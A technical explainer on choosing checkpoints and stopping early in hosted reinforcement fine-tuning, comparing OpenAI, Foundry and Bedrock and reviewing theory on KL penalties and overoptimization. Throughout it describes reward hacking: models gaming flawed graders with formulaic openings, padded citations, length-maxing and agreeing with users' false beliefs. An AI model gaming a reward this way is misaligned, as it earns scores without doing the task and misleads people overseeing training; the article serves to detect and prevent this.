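# Choosing a checkpoint and stopping early in hosted reinforcement fine-tuning

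## How reinforcement fine-tuning works and how a run can go on too long

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further by making high-scoring answers more likely. The customer writes a grader, a program or a prompt to another model, that gives each answer a numeric score, rather than showing the model correct answers to copy. With a hosted service, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, starts a job that runs on the provider's machines, and gets back a model. Amazon sells such a service through Bedrock. OpenAI has closed its own to new users and is winding it down, but its guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, still gives a clear public account of how a job runs.

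If a reinforcement fine-tuning job runs too long, the grader's score can keep rising while the model stops improving or gets worse. Many services save intermediate versions of the model, so the customer can often choose which one to deploy, and the version with the highest score may be the wrong choice.

### The training loop

OpenAI's guide uses the example of a company that wants a model to fill in security questionnaires from an internal policy document. For each question, the model returns a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. Half of the grade depends on whether the label matches a reference answer. For the other half, a second language model rates the explanation between 0 and 1.

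The service takes a batch of prompts and samples several answers to each from the current model. The answers differ because sampling is random. The grader scores each answer, and the service then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make better-scoring answers more likely and worse-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

OpenAI describes the adjustment only as a policy-gradient update, the general name for methods of this type. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names a specific algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.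 PPO, an older method, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

Here are four invented answers to the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?", where the right label is "yes":

| Answer | Label correct? | Explanation rating | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (1) | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| B | yes (1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
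| C | no (0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| D | no (0) | 0.0 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.40. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, with twice as much weight on A and D as on B and C.

Adding 0.2 to all four scores would change none of the advantages, so a grader that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm. The problem arises when it overrates one kind of answer. Suppose the rating model gave B full marks because its explanation opens with a confident reference to the policy. B would then score 1.00, level with A, and because the advantages are calculated only from the scores, the update would reinforce that opening as strongly as it reinforces A's accuracy.

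If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For this reason, OpenAI tells customers not to use RFT when the model already scores at the minimum or maximum. The problem can affect most of a run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a run that rewarded only the final outcome got no learning signal from 137 of its 150 updates.

### Steps, checkpoints and three kinds of score

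A step is one update to the model from one batch of scored answers, and an epoch is one pass through all the training prompts. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. Each step used 4 questions with 8 answers to each, so an epoch took 119 steps and their four epochs took 476 steps. Large developers run many more steps per epoch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes a run of 10,400 steps that covered only 1.6 epochs, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each. Customers of hosted services usually work at a scale closer to that of the legal study. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and a long job will go through so few prompts many times.

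A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from a particular step, which the customer can test or deploy. The base model is the model as it was before the first step. It belongs in any comparison of checkpoints because a run may never improve on it.

Training reward is the mean grader score on the prompts in training. It fluctuates from step to step because each batch contains different prompts, some easier than others. Validation reward is the mean score from the same grader on prompts held out of training. The service reuses the same prompts each time, so the readings are steadier and easier to compare. The two rewards need not match. OpenAI published a log entry from a real job that shows a training reward of 0.42 and a validation reward of 0.68 at step 10 of 20. A gap between them therefore proves little by itself, and the trend in each is what matters.

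Some evidence suggests that held-out data gives the more accurate estimate. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared both kinds of estimate with the true return, the total reward a model actually earns. The estimate from validation episodes followed the true return closely, including when it fell. Training in that work maximised this same return, so the result supports using held-out data but doesn't show whether the reward was worth maximising.

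That requires a third number, the independent score, which measures real task quality and does not come from the training grader. Expert review, hidden tests, or a different, stronger judge can provide this score. It usually costs more than the grader, so customers can afford it at a few checkpoints but not on every answer at every step.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

A step count shows how many updates the model has had. It does not show how much the model's behaviour has changed, since a hundred timid updates may do less than ten large ones. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's distribution of answers, P, and that of a reference model, Q, which is most often the model from before training:

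KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible answers x, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the two models were identical. If the base model had given "yes" a probability of only 0.01, the divergence for the same trained model would be about 3.8 nats. KL divergence grows fastest when the trained model often produces answers that the base model almost never would.

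The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that KL is not a true distance, although people in the field call it "KL distance". Swapping P and Q in the first example changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51 nats. When answers run to hundreds of words, nobody can sum over every possible answer, so engineers sample answers from the trained model, compute the log of the probability each model assigns to them, and average the differences.

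*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early quantitative study of what happens when a model trains too hard against an imperfect score, found that KL from the initial model rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning. Many training recipes include a KL penalty to discourage this drift. A KL figure depends on which reference model is used. DeepSeek, for example, replaced its reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so KL in that run measured drift only since the last replacement.

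KL also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A model that has learned the task and one that has learned to exploit the reward can have the same KL from the base model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that even a small movement can do damage when the exploit is already close to the base model's normal behaviour.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

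Overfitting means doing better on the training prompts than on new prompts of the same kind. In the questionnaire job, the model might learn to answer "needs review" to the question about penetration testing without learning to check the policy. Training reward keeps rising, while validation reward stalls and may then fall.

Overoptimization means training past the point where a higher grader score still means higher quality. Here the model might learn to open every explanation with that confident reference to the policy. This habit raises the grader's score as much on new questions as on training questions, so training reward and validation reward rise together, and only the independent score falls. The textbook on human feedback makes the same distinction. Overfitting involves measurements of the same task on different data, whereas an overoptimized model has improved at what the grader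 measures, but the grader is a flawed measure of quality.

The scores below are invented. Both runs start from the same place at step 100.

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100, either run | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Step 400, run that overfits | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Step 400, run that overoptimizes | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

A customer who chooses the checkpoint with the highest validation reward correctly goes back to step 100 in the overfitting run. In the overoptimized run, the same customer chooses step 400, which has the highest validation reward by a wide margin but is the worst model in the table. More held-out prompts would not help, because they would only measure the 0.82 validation reward more precisely. Amazon advises customers to watch for training rewards that increase while validation rewards decrease. This is a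 sound test for overfitting, but it does not detect overoptimization.

Training on the same prompts many times does not always cause overfitting. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* describes runs that sampled hundreds of thousands of answers to a few thousand prompts, repeating the prompts many times without overfitting. This may be because the model trains on new answers it generates rather than fixed text it could memorise. If so, overoptimization may be more common than overfitting in RFT, though nobody seems to have counted how often each occurs.

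*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives the cleanest demonstration of overoptimization because it includes a control. The task was to explain a decision by citing the features behind it, and an exact checker could score every explanation. The model improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on held-out items when trained on the exact score. When trained for the same 150 steps on a flawed grader, which checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, it learned to cite eight features where three were enough. On 96 held-out items, its score from the flawed grader was 0.940, while its exact score fell to 0.667. The drop from 0.731 is modest for a set that small, but the gap between 0.940 and 0.667 is large even so, and validation reward from the flawed grader would have shown only the 0.940.

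Few customers have an exact checker. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge instead. They trained a model on medical prompts, with a cheap language model as the training judge, scoring each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to a separate medical benchmark. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Overfitting to the training prompts cannot explain this, since the training judge's score was rising on prompts outside the training set. A fixed bias in the stronger judge cannot explain it either, because that would shift the judge's whole curve up or down by a constant amount. Yang and colleagues concede that a bias that changes as the model changes could explain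 the divergence. They also looked at which criteria the training judge was over-crediting, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

DeepSeek had this problem with a flagship model. When it trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while results on Codeforces programming problems fell, and the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. Strictly, this shows damage to a different skill from the one being rewarded, but the distinction would matter little to a customer who needs both.

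Wahi notes that an exploit can be present from the first step, or can raise the grader's score without changing quality. A flawed grader therefore doesn't always make quality rise and then fall, and an independent score that stays flat while the reward climbs is also a warning sign.

The independent score can also be badly designed. In the legal run by Sahoo and Shenk, the grader scored citations, jargon and length, but not whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mostly because the model's text grew until it filled the length limit and no longer included a readable final answer. Sahoo and Shenk also logged a second measure during training, worth +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout. Random guessing and never answering both average about zero on that scale, so the measure didn't reveal the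 drop in accuracy.

Using a stronger judge is not always enough either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained checkpoint with its base model, using frontier models as judges. The judges preferred the checkpoint when they were given the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the base model when they were not. The rubric omitted qualities such as factual precision and conciseness, so even a judge that applied it perfectly would miss them. An independent score is useful only if it measures something different from the grader's score or draws on different evidence.

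## What hosted services save, measure and let customers set

A customer can deploy a checkpoint only if the service saved it and kept it. Services differ in when they save checkpoints, how they choose which ones to keep, and whether they stop a run automatically. The table compares the services on Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI's, which is closing.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
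|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves a checkpoint | At each validation step, and when the customer pauses the job | Automatically during the run, on a schedule that is unclear for RFT, and when the customer pauses the job | At the end of the job; no schedule given for earlier versions |
| Which checkpoints it keeps | The three with the highest validation reward | Unclear for RFT; the three most recent in supervised fine-tuning | The finished model |
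| What it measures on held-out prompts | Mean grader score, with a separate score for each part of a combined grader | Mean grader score and length of reasoning | Mean grader score and length of answers |
| Whether training stops by itself | Only at the end of the data | Pauses once costs reach $5,000 | Yes, when validation metrics level off |
| Whether the customer can set a KL penalty | No such setting listed | No such setting listed | No such setting listed |

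On all three services, validation reward comes from the customer's own grader, so customers who want an independent score have to produce it themselves. The table is based on the companies' documentation, which is good evidence of what a customer can do. But a company can document a feature without testing it against the alternatives, so the documentation does little to show that a default setting leads to a good choice of model.

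### Which services still accept jobs

OpenAI's column is now mostly of historical interest because the company is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to its current notice, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs from January 6, 2027.

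RFT probably ended sooner. OpenAI offered it on only one model, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. An earlier copy of OpenAI's shutdown schedule, *Deprecations*, listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and customers' fine-tuned versions of it. o4-mini has since been removed from the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with its having shut down on time. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard to close on November 30. Customers had used the dashboard to read the answers behind each validation score, so anyone who did not export those answers can probably no longer rescore them with a better judge.

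Microsoft also sells RFT on o4-mini, with later end dates. In its schedule as of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the ordinary o4-mini on October 16, 2026, but to let existing customers keep training it until at least April 16, 2027 and run their fine-tuned versions until October 16, 2027. New customers lost the option to train it in October 2026. Foundry also offers RFT on GPT-5, which Microsoft (2026) made generally available in May, but only to customers it invites. The ordinary GPT-5 retires there on February 6, 2027, and Microsoft's general policy is not to end training on a model before the ordinary version retires. If Microsoft kept to its schedule, a new customer without an invitation has had no OpenAI model to train with RFT on Foundry since mid-October.

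Amazon still sells RFT on Bedrock and through SageMaker, its platform for machine-learning engineers. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, also offers it.

### Which checkpoints survive a run

OpenAI documented its rule for keeping checkpoints more fully than the other services did. The service ran the current model on the validation prompts and saved a full checkpoint at intervals the customer could set. It kept the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward.

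The interval therefore determined which versions could exist. A 20-step job that validated every 10 steps would have produced only two. Validating more often gave the customer more versions to choose from but slowed the job. In the log entry that OpenAI published from a real job, validation took 102 of the step's 732 seconds.

Keeping the top three works well against overfitting. Validation reward peaks and then falls, so the survivors cluster around the peak and the service deletes the weaker versions on either side. It can fail badly against overoptimization, as these invented figures show:

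| Validation step | Validation reward | Independent score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.55 | No |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.63 | No |
| 60 | 0.71 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 80 | 0.76 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.47 | Yes |

The best model in the run, from step 40, is no longer available. A careful customer who pays experts to review the three remaining checkpoints will pick step 60, which is only 0.03 worse. The loss depends on how long the run continues past the peak. If both trends had continued to step 200, the remaining checkpoints would be from steps 160, 180 and 200, and expert review could only find the least bad of them.

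Something similar could have happened in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment. The stronger judge rated the checkpoint from around step 240 highest. A service that kept only the three checkpoints with the highest scores from the training judge would have deleted it as soon as three later checkpoints scored higher with that judge.

The ranking can also be noisy. The token counts in OpenAI's log entry imply that its validation reward was the average of only 20 graded answers. One answer changing from 0 to 1 would raise that average by 0.05, the entire difference between steps 40 and 60 in the table above.

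Microsoft's rule is less clear. Its guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes saving a checkpoint at the end of each epoch and keeping the three most recent, but those instructions are for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. The clearest statement about RFT is in Microsoft's 2025 guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, which told customers that they could deploy checkpoints the service had made automatically as well as those they had made by pausing. The guide didn't specify how many checkpoints the service keeps. If Foundry does keep the three most recent checkpoints in RFT, its rule is worse than OpenAI's for a run that overfits, because the service can delete the best checkpoint and keep three weaker ones from later in the run. If the grader's score rises throughout the run, both rules keep the same three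 checkpoints.

Pausing lets the customer get around both rules. On OpenAI's service, a pause stopped training and created a snapshot of the model at the current step. After a safety screening, the customer could use the snapshot like any other fine-tuned model, test it on separate prompts, and then resume the job from the same point. Foundry works the same way. A customer who pauses at regular intervals, say every 40 steps, gets a set of checkpoints chosen without the grader.

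The drawback of pausing is that it saves only the model's current state. A customer who later learns that step 40 was the best can't go back and pause there, so they have to decide in advance when to pause and accept some waiting. The waiting did not increase what OpenAI charged, because the company billed only for time in the core training loop and not for safety evaluations.

Foundry also automatically pauses every RFT job when training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further spending limit. The pause is a useful time to run an independent test, but it isn't a good reason to deploy the latest checkpoint, because the amount spent has no particular connection with quality.

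It isn't clear that Bedrock customers can choose among checkpoints. AWS says in its overview that training continues until the data runs out or the customer stops the job at a chosen checkpoint, but that sentence matches one in OpenAI's guide almost word for word. AWS's practical instructions, *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models*, cover only deploying the model from a completed job. A customer who needs to compare several versions may have to run several jobs with different numbers of epochs.

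### What the services measure on held-out prompts

Foundry customers control validation through two settings. `eval_interval` is the number of training steps between evaluations, and `eval_samples` is the number of samples used in each. Both now default to automatic. In the 2025 preview, Foundry by default evaluated after every step and averaged five answers to each validation prompt, which customers could raise to ten. Bedrock customers can set the interval from 1 to 100 steps but can't set the number of answers. The name of Bedrock's validation metric ends in "mean@1", which suggests one answer per prompt.

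Foundry also lets customers read the model's answers while an RFT job runs, through a linked evaluation that shows prompts, responses and grades. Customers could previously evaluate a job only after it had finished, so a badly chosen grader could waste the whole budget, according to *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* on Microsoft's blog (GinaLee, 2025). The grades still come from the job's own grader, so the responses are more useful for catching overoptimization. A person can read twenty responses from step 40 and twenty from step 100 and notice, for example, that every explanation now opens with the same confident sentence.

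Microsoft also gives customers a simpler test, which is to compare training and validation rewards. If the two "diverge significantly", it says, the model may be reward hacking (exploiting the grader instead of doing the task) and the grader needs more work. The advice has some basis, because wrong reference answers in a few training prompts can cause such a gap. The model can learn to give those wrong answers and earn full reward for them, which raises the training reward but not the validation reward, since the validation set doesn't contain the same mistakes.

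However, a gap between training and validation reward is not a reliable general test for reward hacking. Ordinary overfitting also produces a gap, even with a perfect grader, and a customer who follows Microsoft's advice will then rewrite a grader that was fine. More seriously, a trick that fools the grader on any prompt produces no gap, so a customer who watched only for a gap would think the run was healthy.

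Microsoft has since published better advice. Its best-practices post (Microsoft, 2026) lists two signs of reward hacking: evaluation scores that improve while visible output quality gets worse, and responses that meet the grader's criteria without doing what the customer wanted. Its example is a software tool call that passes a pattern check but makes no sense. Someone has to look at the outputs to notice either sign. The post also recommends diverse held-out prompts from real use, which help only if the model's trick fails on unusual prompts.

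Some of the other measurements can help at no extra cost. When a customer combined several graders, OpenAI reported training and validation reward for each one. Suppose validation reward in the security-questionnaire job, where the label and the explanation count equally, rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If the label score stayed at 0.60 and the explanation rating rose from 0.60 to 0.90, the whole gain came from the explanation rating, whose grader is easier to fool. The gain might still be real, since explanations can improve without the labels improving, but the customer has reason to read the explanations and check.

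Answer length is another signal that is easy to measure. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* advises customers to suspect a model whose answers get much longer as its reward rises. That check would have caught Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, whose text grew until it reached the length limit, but it would miss a trick that changes only the wording of an opening sentence. Length is harder to interpret in reasoning models because the amount of reasoning typically rises and falls during a normal job, as Microsoft points out.

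Bedrock also reports policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. AWS expects a gentle decline to a stable level and treats a sharp drop to near zero as a sign that the model has collapsed into repeating one response. A model can drift far from the base model and still give varied answers, so entropy does not measure drift.

### When training stops by itself

Of the three services in the table, only Bedrock ends a run based on the model's performance. AWS says its EarlyStopping feature, on by default, monitors validation metrics and ends training once further steps seem unlikely to bring meaningful improvement. Another AWS guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, says more confidently that "training stops when it should".

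The validation metrics come from the customer's grader, so the rule inherits the grader's flaws. Of the two invented runs in the previous section, a rule of this type would stop the one that overfits, though the customer could already see the overfitting on the validation graph. It would let the other run continue, because the graph doesn't show overoptimization. Having automatic stopping may also make the customer less inclined to check for overoptimization.

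It works better when the grader is sound. In AWS's example, a run on school mathematics problems with checkable answers, validation reward levelled off after about 40 steps, so there was little reason to pay for more training.

How quickly the rule can react depends on how often the service validates. Bedrock's default interval is 10 steps or the number of training prompts divided by the batch size, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 prompts and the batch size of 128 that AWS recommends, Bedrock validates about every eight steps, or once per epoch. AWS suggests 6 to 12 epochs for smaller datasets, so the service would have at most 12 validation results on which to base a decision to stop. It cannot detect a plateau until at least one result has failed to improve on the best so far. Customers can shorten the interval to validate more often.

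AWS does not say how large an improvement counts as meaningful or how many flat readings the service waits for before stopping. It is also unclear from AWS's description whether the customer receives the model from the last step or from the best earlier reading. If it is from the last step, it will always come from somewhat after the peak in validation reward.

It is also doubtful whether customers can turn early stopping off. "Enabled by default" normally implies a switch, but none of the eight settings that customers can send with a job (AWS's *RFTHyperParameters*) controls stopping. Validation data is optional on Bedrock, so a customer could try omitting it so that the rule has nothing to monitor, though that would also remove the most useful graph. The lack of a switch would matter to anyone who wants to train for a fixed number of steps and then compare the results with an independent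 score, since a job that ends early may never produce the later models.

On SageMaker, AWS leaves more of the decision to the customer. For Nova models, AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* lists four reasons to stop: the model has reached its target, rewards have levelled off, validation performance is getting worse, or the budget has run out. Levelling rewards and falling validation performance both show up in the grader's scores, so they share the weakness of Bedrock's automatic rule. The target is the most useful of the four because the customer can define it as an independent score, such as the share of answers that an expert would accept without changes.

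Fireworks AI runs one epoch by default and recommends one or two more if reward is still climbing steadily near the end, but warns that too many epochs risk overfitting. If reward is climbing because the model is exploiting flaws in the grader, the extra epochs make the model worse. An independent test of the model from the first epoch would help customers detect this before they pay for another.

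### KL penalties and the settings that remain

A KL penalty would let customers directly limit drift from the base model, but none of the three services in the table lists one among its RFT settings. OpenAI had a setting called beta that penalised distance from a reference model, but according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, it belongs to direct preference optimization, a separate method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI listed seven settings for reinforcement jobs. Microsoft also has seven, of which batch size, learning rate and number of epochs also apply to supervised fine-tuning. The other four are the two evaluation settings, reasoning effort, and a multiplier on the computing power spent exploring different answers. Bedrock's eight settings are similar.

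The services may still use a KL penalty, even though customers cannot set one. Bedrock uses GRPO, which included a KL penalty when DeepSeek first published it, but Amazon may apply the penalty at a fixed strength or leave it out. Customers cannot see its effect either, because KL divergence is not among the metrics that AWS lists for Bedrock or in the log entry that OpenAI published. To estimate the divergence, they would need the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to sampled answers, which a hosted service may not provide.

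What customers can control is how many passes the model makes through the data and how large each update is. The companies' advice on both varies widely:

| Service | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Chosen automatically unless the customer sets a number | A multiplier on the rate used in the model's original training |
| Amazon Bedrock | 1 to 50; AWS suggests 6–12 for small datasets and 3–6 for larger ones | 0.0000001 to 0.001; AWS suggests 0.0001 |
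| Amazon SageMaker, Nova models | AWS suggests 1 | AWS suggests 0.0000001 |
| Fireworks AI | 1 to 10; default 1 | 0.00001 to 0.0005; default 0.0001 |

AWS's suggested learning rate for Bedrock is a thousand times its suggested rate for Nova on SageMaker. Part of the difference may come from the training method. Bedrock uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. AWS reports that LoRA works best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, but that still leaves a factor of a hundred. AWS's sample request for a Nova job on Bedrock also uses 0.00001, a tenth of what the company recommends elsewhere. The models and software differ, so both figures may be right, but a customer who moves from one service to another should not reuse the old settings.

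Step counts do not transfer between services either, and without a KL figure customers have no common scale for comparing them. Microsoft expects the number of epochs and the compute multiplier to affect quality most, and advises changing one setting at a time. This is sensible, but each change means paying for another run. Testing several checkpoints from a single run is usually cheaper, if the service has kept them.

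## What theory says about stopping early and limiting drift

Training on an imperfect grader usually helps at first because, among the answers the model already gives, those with higher scores tend to be better. Further training can do harm because it changes the model's answers, and higher scores may not indicate better quality among the new ones.

Early in the security-questionnaire job, some answers are careless and others are careful. The careful ones score higher, so rewarding high scores improves the model. After enough steps, few careless answers are left, and most of the remaining variation in score may be between careful answers and answers with the confident opening that the rating model overrates. Rewarding high scores then makes the model worse, even though the grader hasn't changed.

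Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that under an idealised form of optimisation, real quality rises as long as score and quality are positively correlated among the model's current answers, and falls once that correlation turns negative. Their paper is about robot planning, but the proof applies to any set of scored outputs. People usually validate a grader on the base model's answers, which only shows whether quality will rise at the start of training.

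The same logic applies to habits that the grader never scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy GRPO run in which a trait that earned no reward spread because it tended to occur in rewarded answers.

Quality can peak more than once. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods such as best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. They conclude that quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, suppose answers are good if their scores fall in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer is 59% with one sample, 37% with three, 70% with twenty and almost zero with 500. The conclusion does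 hold if quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases. A customer who sees quality dip at one checkpoint can't be sure that the best one has already passed.

### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop. The paper represents each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and average reward rises as the point moves in that direction.

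Training starts inside the solid and moves in the grader's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face and slides along it. Sliding still raises the grader's score, but more slowly, and it may lower the true reward.

The rule is to stop when the grader's score gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle that could separate the true reward from the grader. If the path runs at an angle φ to the grader's direction, the score rises at cos φ times the fastest rate. The true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from the path, so it could fall once that total exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The stopping threshold is 17% of the fastest rate for a θ of 10 degrees, 50% for 30 degrees, and 87% for 60 degrees.

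Karwowski and colleagues prove that if θ is correct, true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the gains also shrink steadily along the path, the rule picks the point with the best worst-case result. Overestimating θ only makes the run stop too soon, but underestimating it removes the guarantee, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

Their experiments covered small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. Training on the proxy made true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented all of these drops. But it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. At the stopping point, most of the true rewards consistent with θ would still rise with more training. The rule stops because one of them would fall, so it suits a customer for whom a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

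The geometry also implies that waiting for the grader's score to level off, as Bedrock's automatic rule does, makes sense only if the grader is almost perfect. This is because a gain of nearly zero corresponds to a θ of nearly zero.

Applying the rule itself to a language model would be very hard. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, but θ depends on all possible answers, including ones the base model almost never writes. Applying the rule also requires measuring the distance between successive models in a space with a coordinate for every possible answer.

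### What a KL penalty does to a rare trick

A KL penalty limits drift by changing what training aims for. The objective becomes

mean grader score − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible model under this objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

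optimal probability of x = base probability of x × exp(reward of x / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in the 2000s.

Suppose the base model uses a trick in one answer in 1,000, and the trick earns a reward of 1 while all other answers earn 0. At β = 0.2, the trick's weight is 0.001 × exp(5), or 0.148, against 0.999 for all other answers. Its share of answers is then 0.148 / 1.147, or about 13%.

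| β | Share of answers using the trick | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 6.9 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the model go from using the trick occasionally to using it almost always. The starting model uses the trick in one answer in 1,000, so a model that always uses it has a KL divergence of ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats. At β = 0.2 the KL penalty is 1.38, more than the reward of 1. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.69, so the trick gives a net gain. The break-even point is about β = 0.145. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the trick's rarity, so it would only double for a trick used in one answer in a million.

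Something similar happens with real model probabilities. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that answered 3.1% of trivia questions wrongly after the user had voiced a false belief. They paired it with a judge that rewarded agreement with the user and calculated the optimum exactly. With a penalty equivalent to β = 0.25, the model at the optimum was wrong 37.7% of the time.

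In a real fine-tuning job, good answers also earn reward. In the next invented example, the base model gives careless answers 69.9% of the time, careful ones 30% and trick ones 0.1%. The grader scores them 0, 0.8 and 1. Only the careful answers are good, so their share measures the model's real quality.

| β | Careful answers | Trick answers | Mean grader score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
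| Base model | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 48.8% | 0.2% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 95.1% | 0.9% | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| 0.02 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.00 | 6.8 |

Weakening the penalty first raises quality and then greatly lowers it, while the grader's score keeps rising. Quality peaks at 98% near β = 0.126, where the mean score reaches 0.8. At lower β, a careful answer scores below average, so more optimisation makes careful answers rarer. The trick takes over at a much lower β than in the first example because it beats the best honest answer by 0.2 instead of 1. A safe β therefore depends on how much the grader overrates the trick relative to good answers, which a customer can't know before finding the trick.

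The formula describes where training would settle, but real training may not follow it. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO settles somewhere else because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes the penalty count for less as the model concentrates on one answer. If that answer is a trick, the weaker penalty does less to pull the model away from it.

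Replacing the reference model during a run, as DeepSeek did, also weakens the penalty. In theory, k stages at a given β produce the same policy as one stage at β/k, so two stages at 0.2 would take the trick in the first example from 13% to 96%. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested such resets and found significantly higher true reward than in a single stage. The formula does not predict this, probably because the path training takes also affects the result.

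### What stopping early adds

A short run offers some protection that the formula leaves out, because the model can learn a trick only from answers that contain it, and a short run may produce few of those. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal run, each step used 32 answers, so a trick with a probability of 0.001 per answer would turn up about once in 31 steps.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that the protection holds even if every possible answer, rather than only the sampled ones, contributes to each update. A rare answer would still contribute only in proportion to its probability. So up to any chosen time, grader errors barely affect training if they fall on answers that are rare enough at the start.

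"Rare enough" is a demanding condition, because the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. If the scores are off by at most 1 and the model's internal features have length 1, a trick with a probability of 0.001 stays within a 1% tolerance only until time 0.3 in the theory's units. By then, the odds between any two answers will have changed by less than a factor of two, so the guarantee ends before the model has learned much. The proof also assumes a simplified model with a single prompt.

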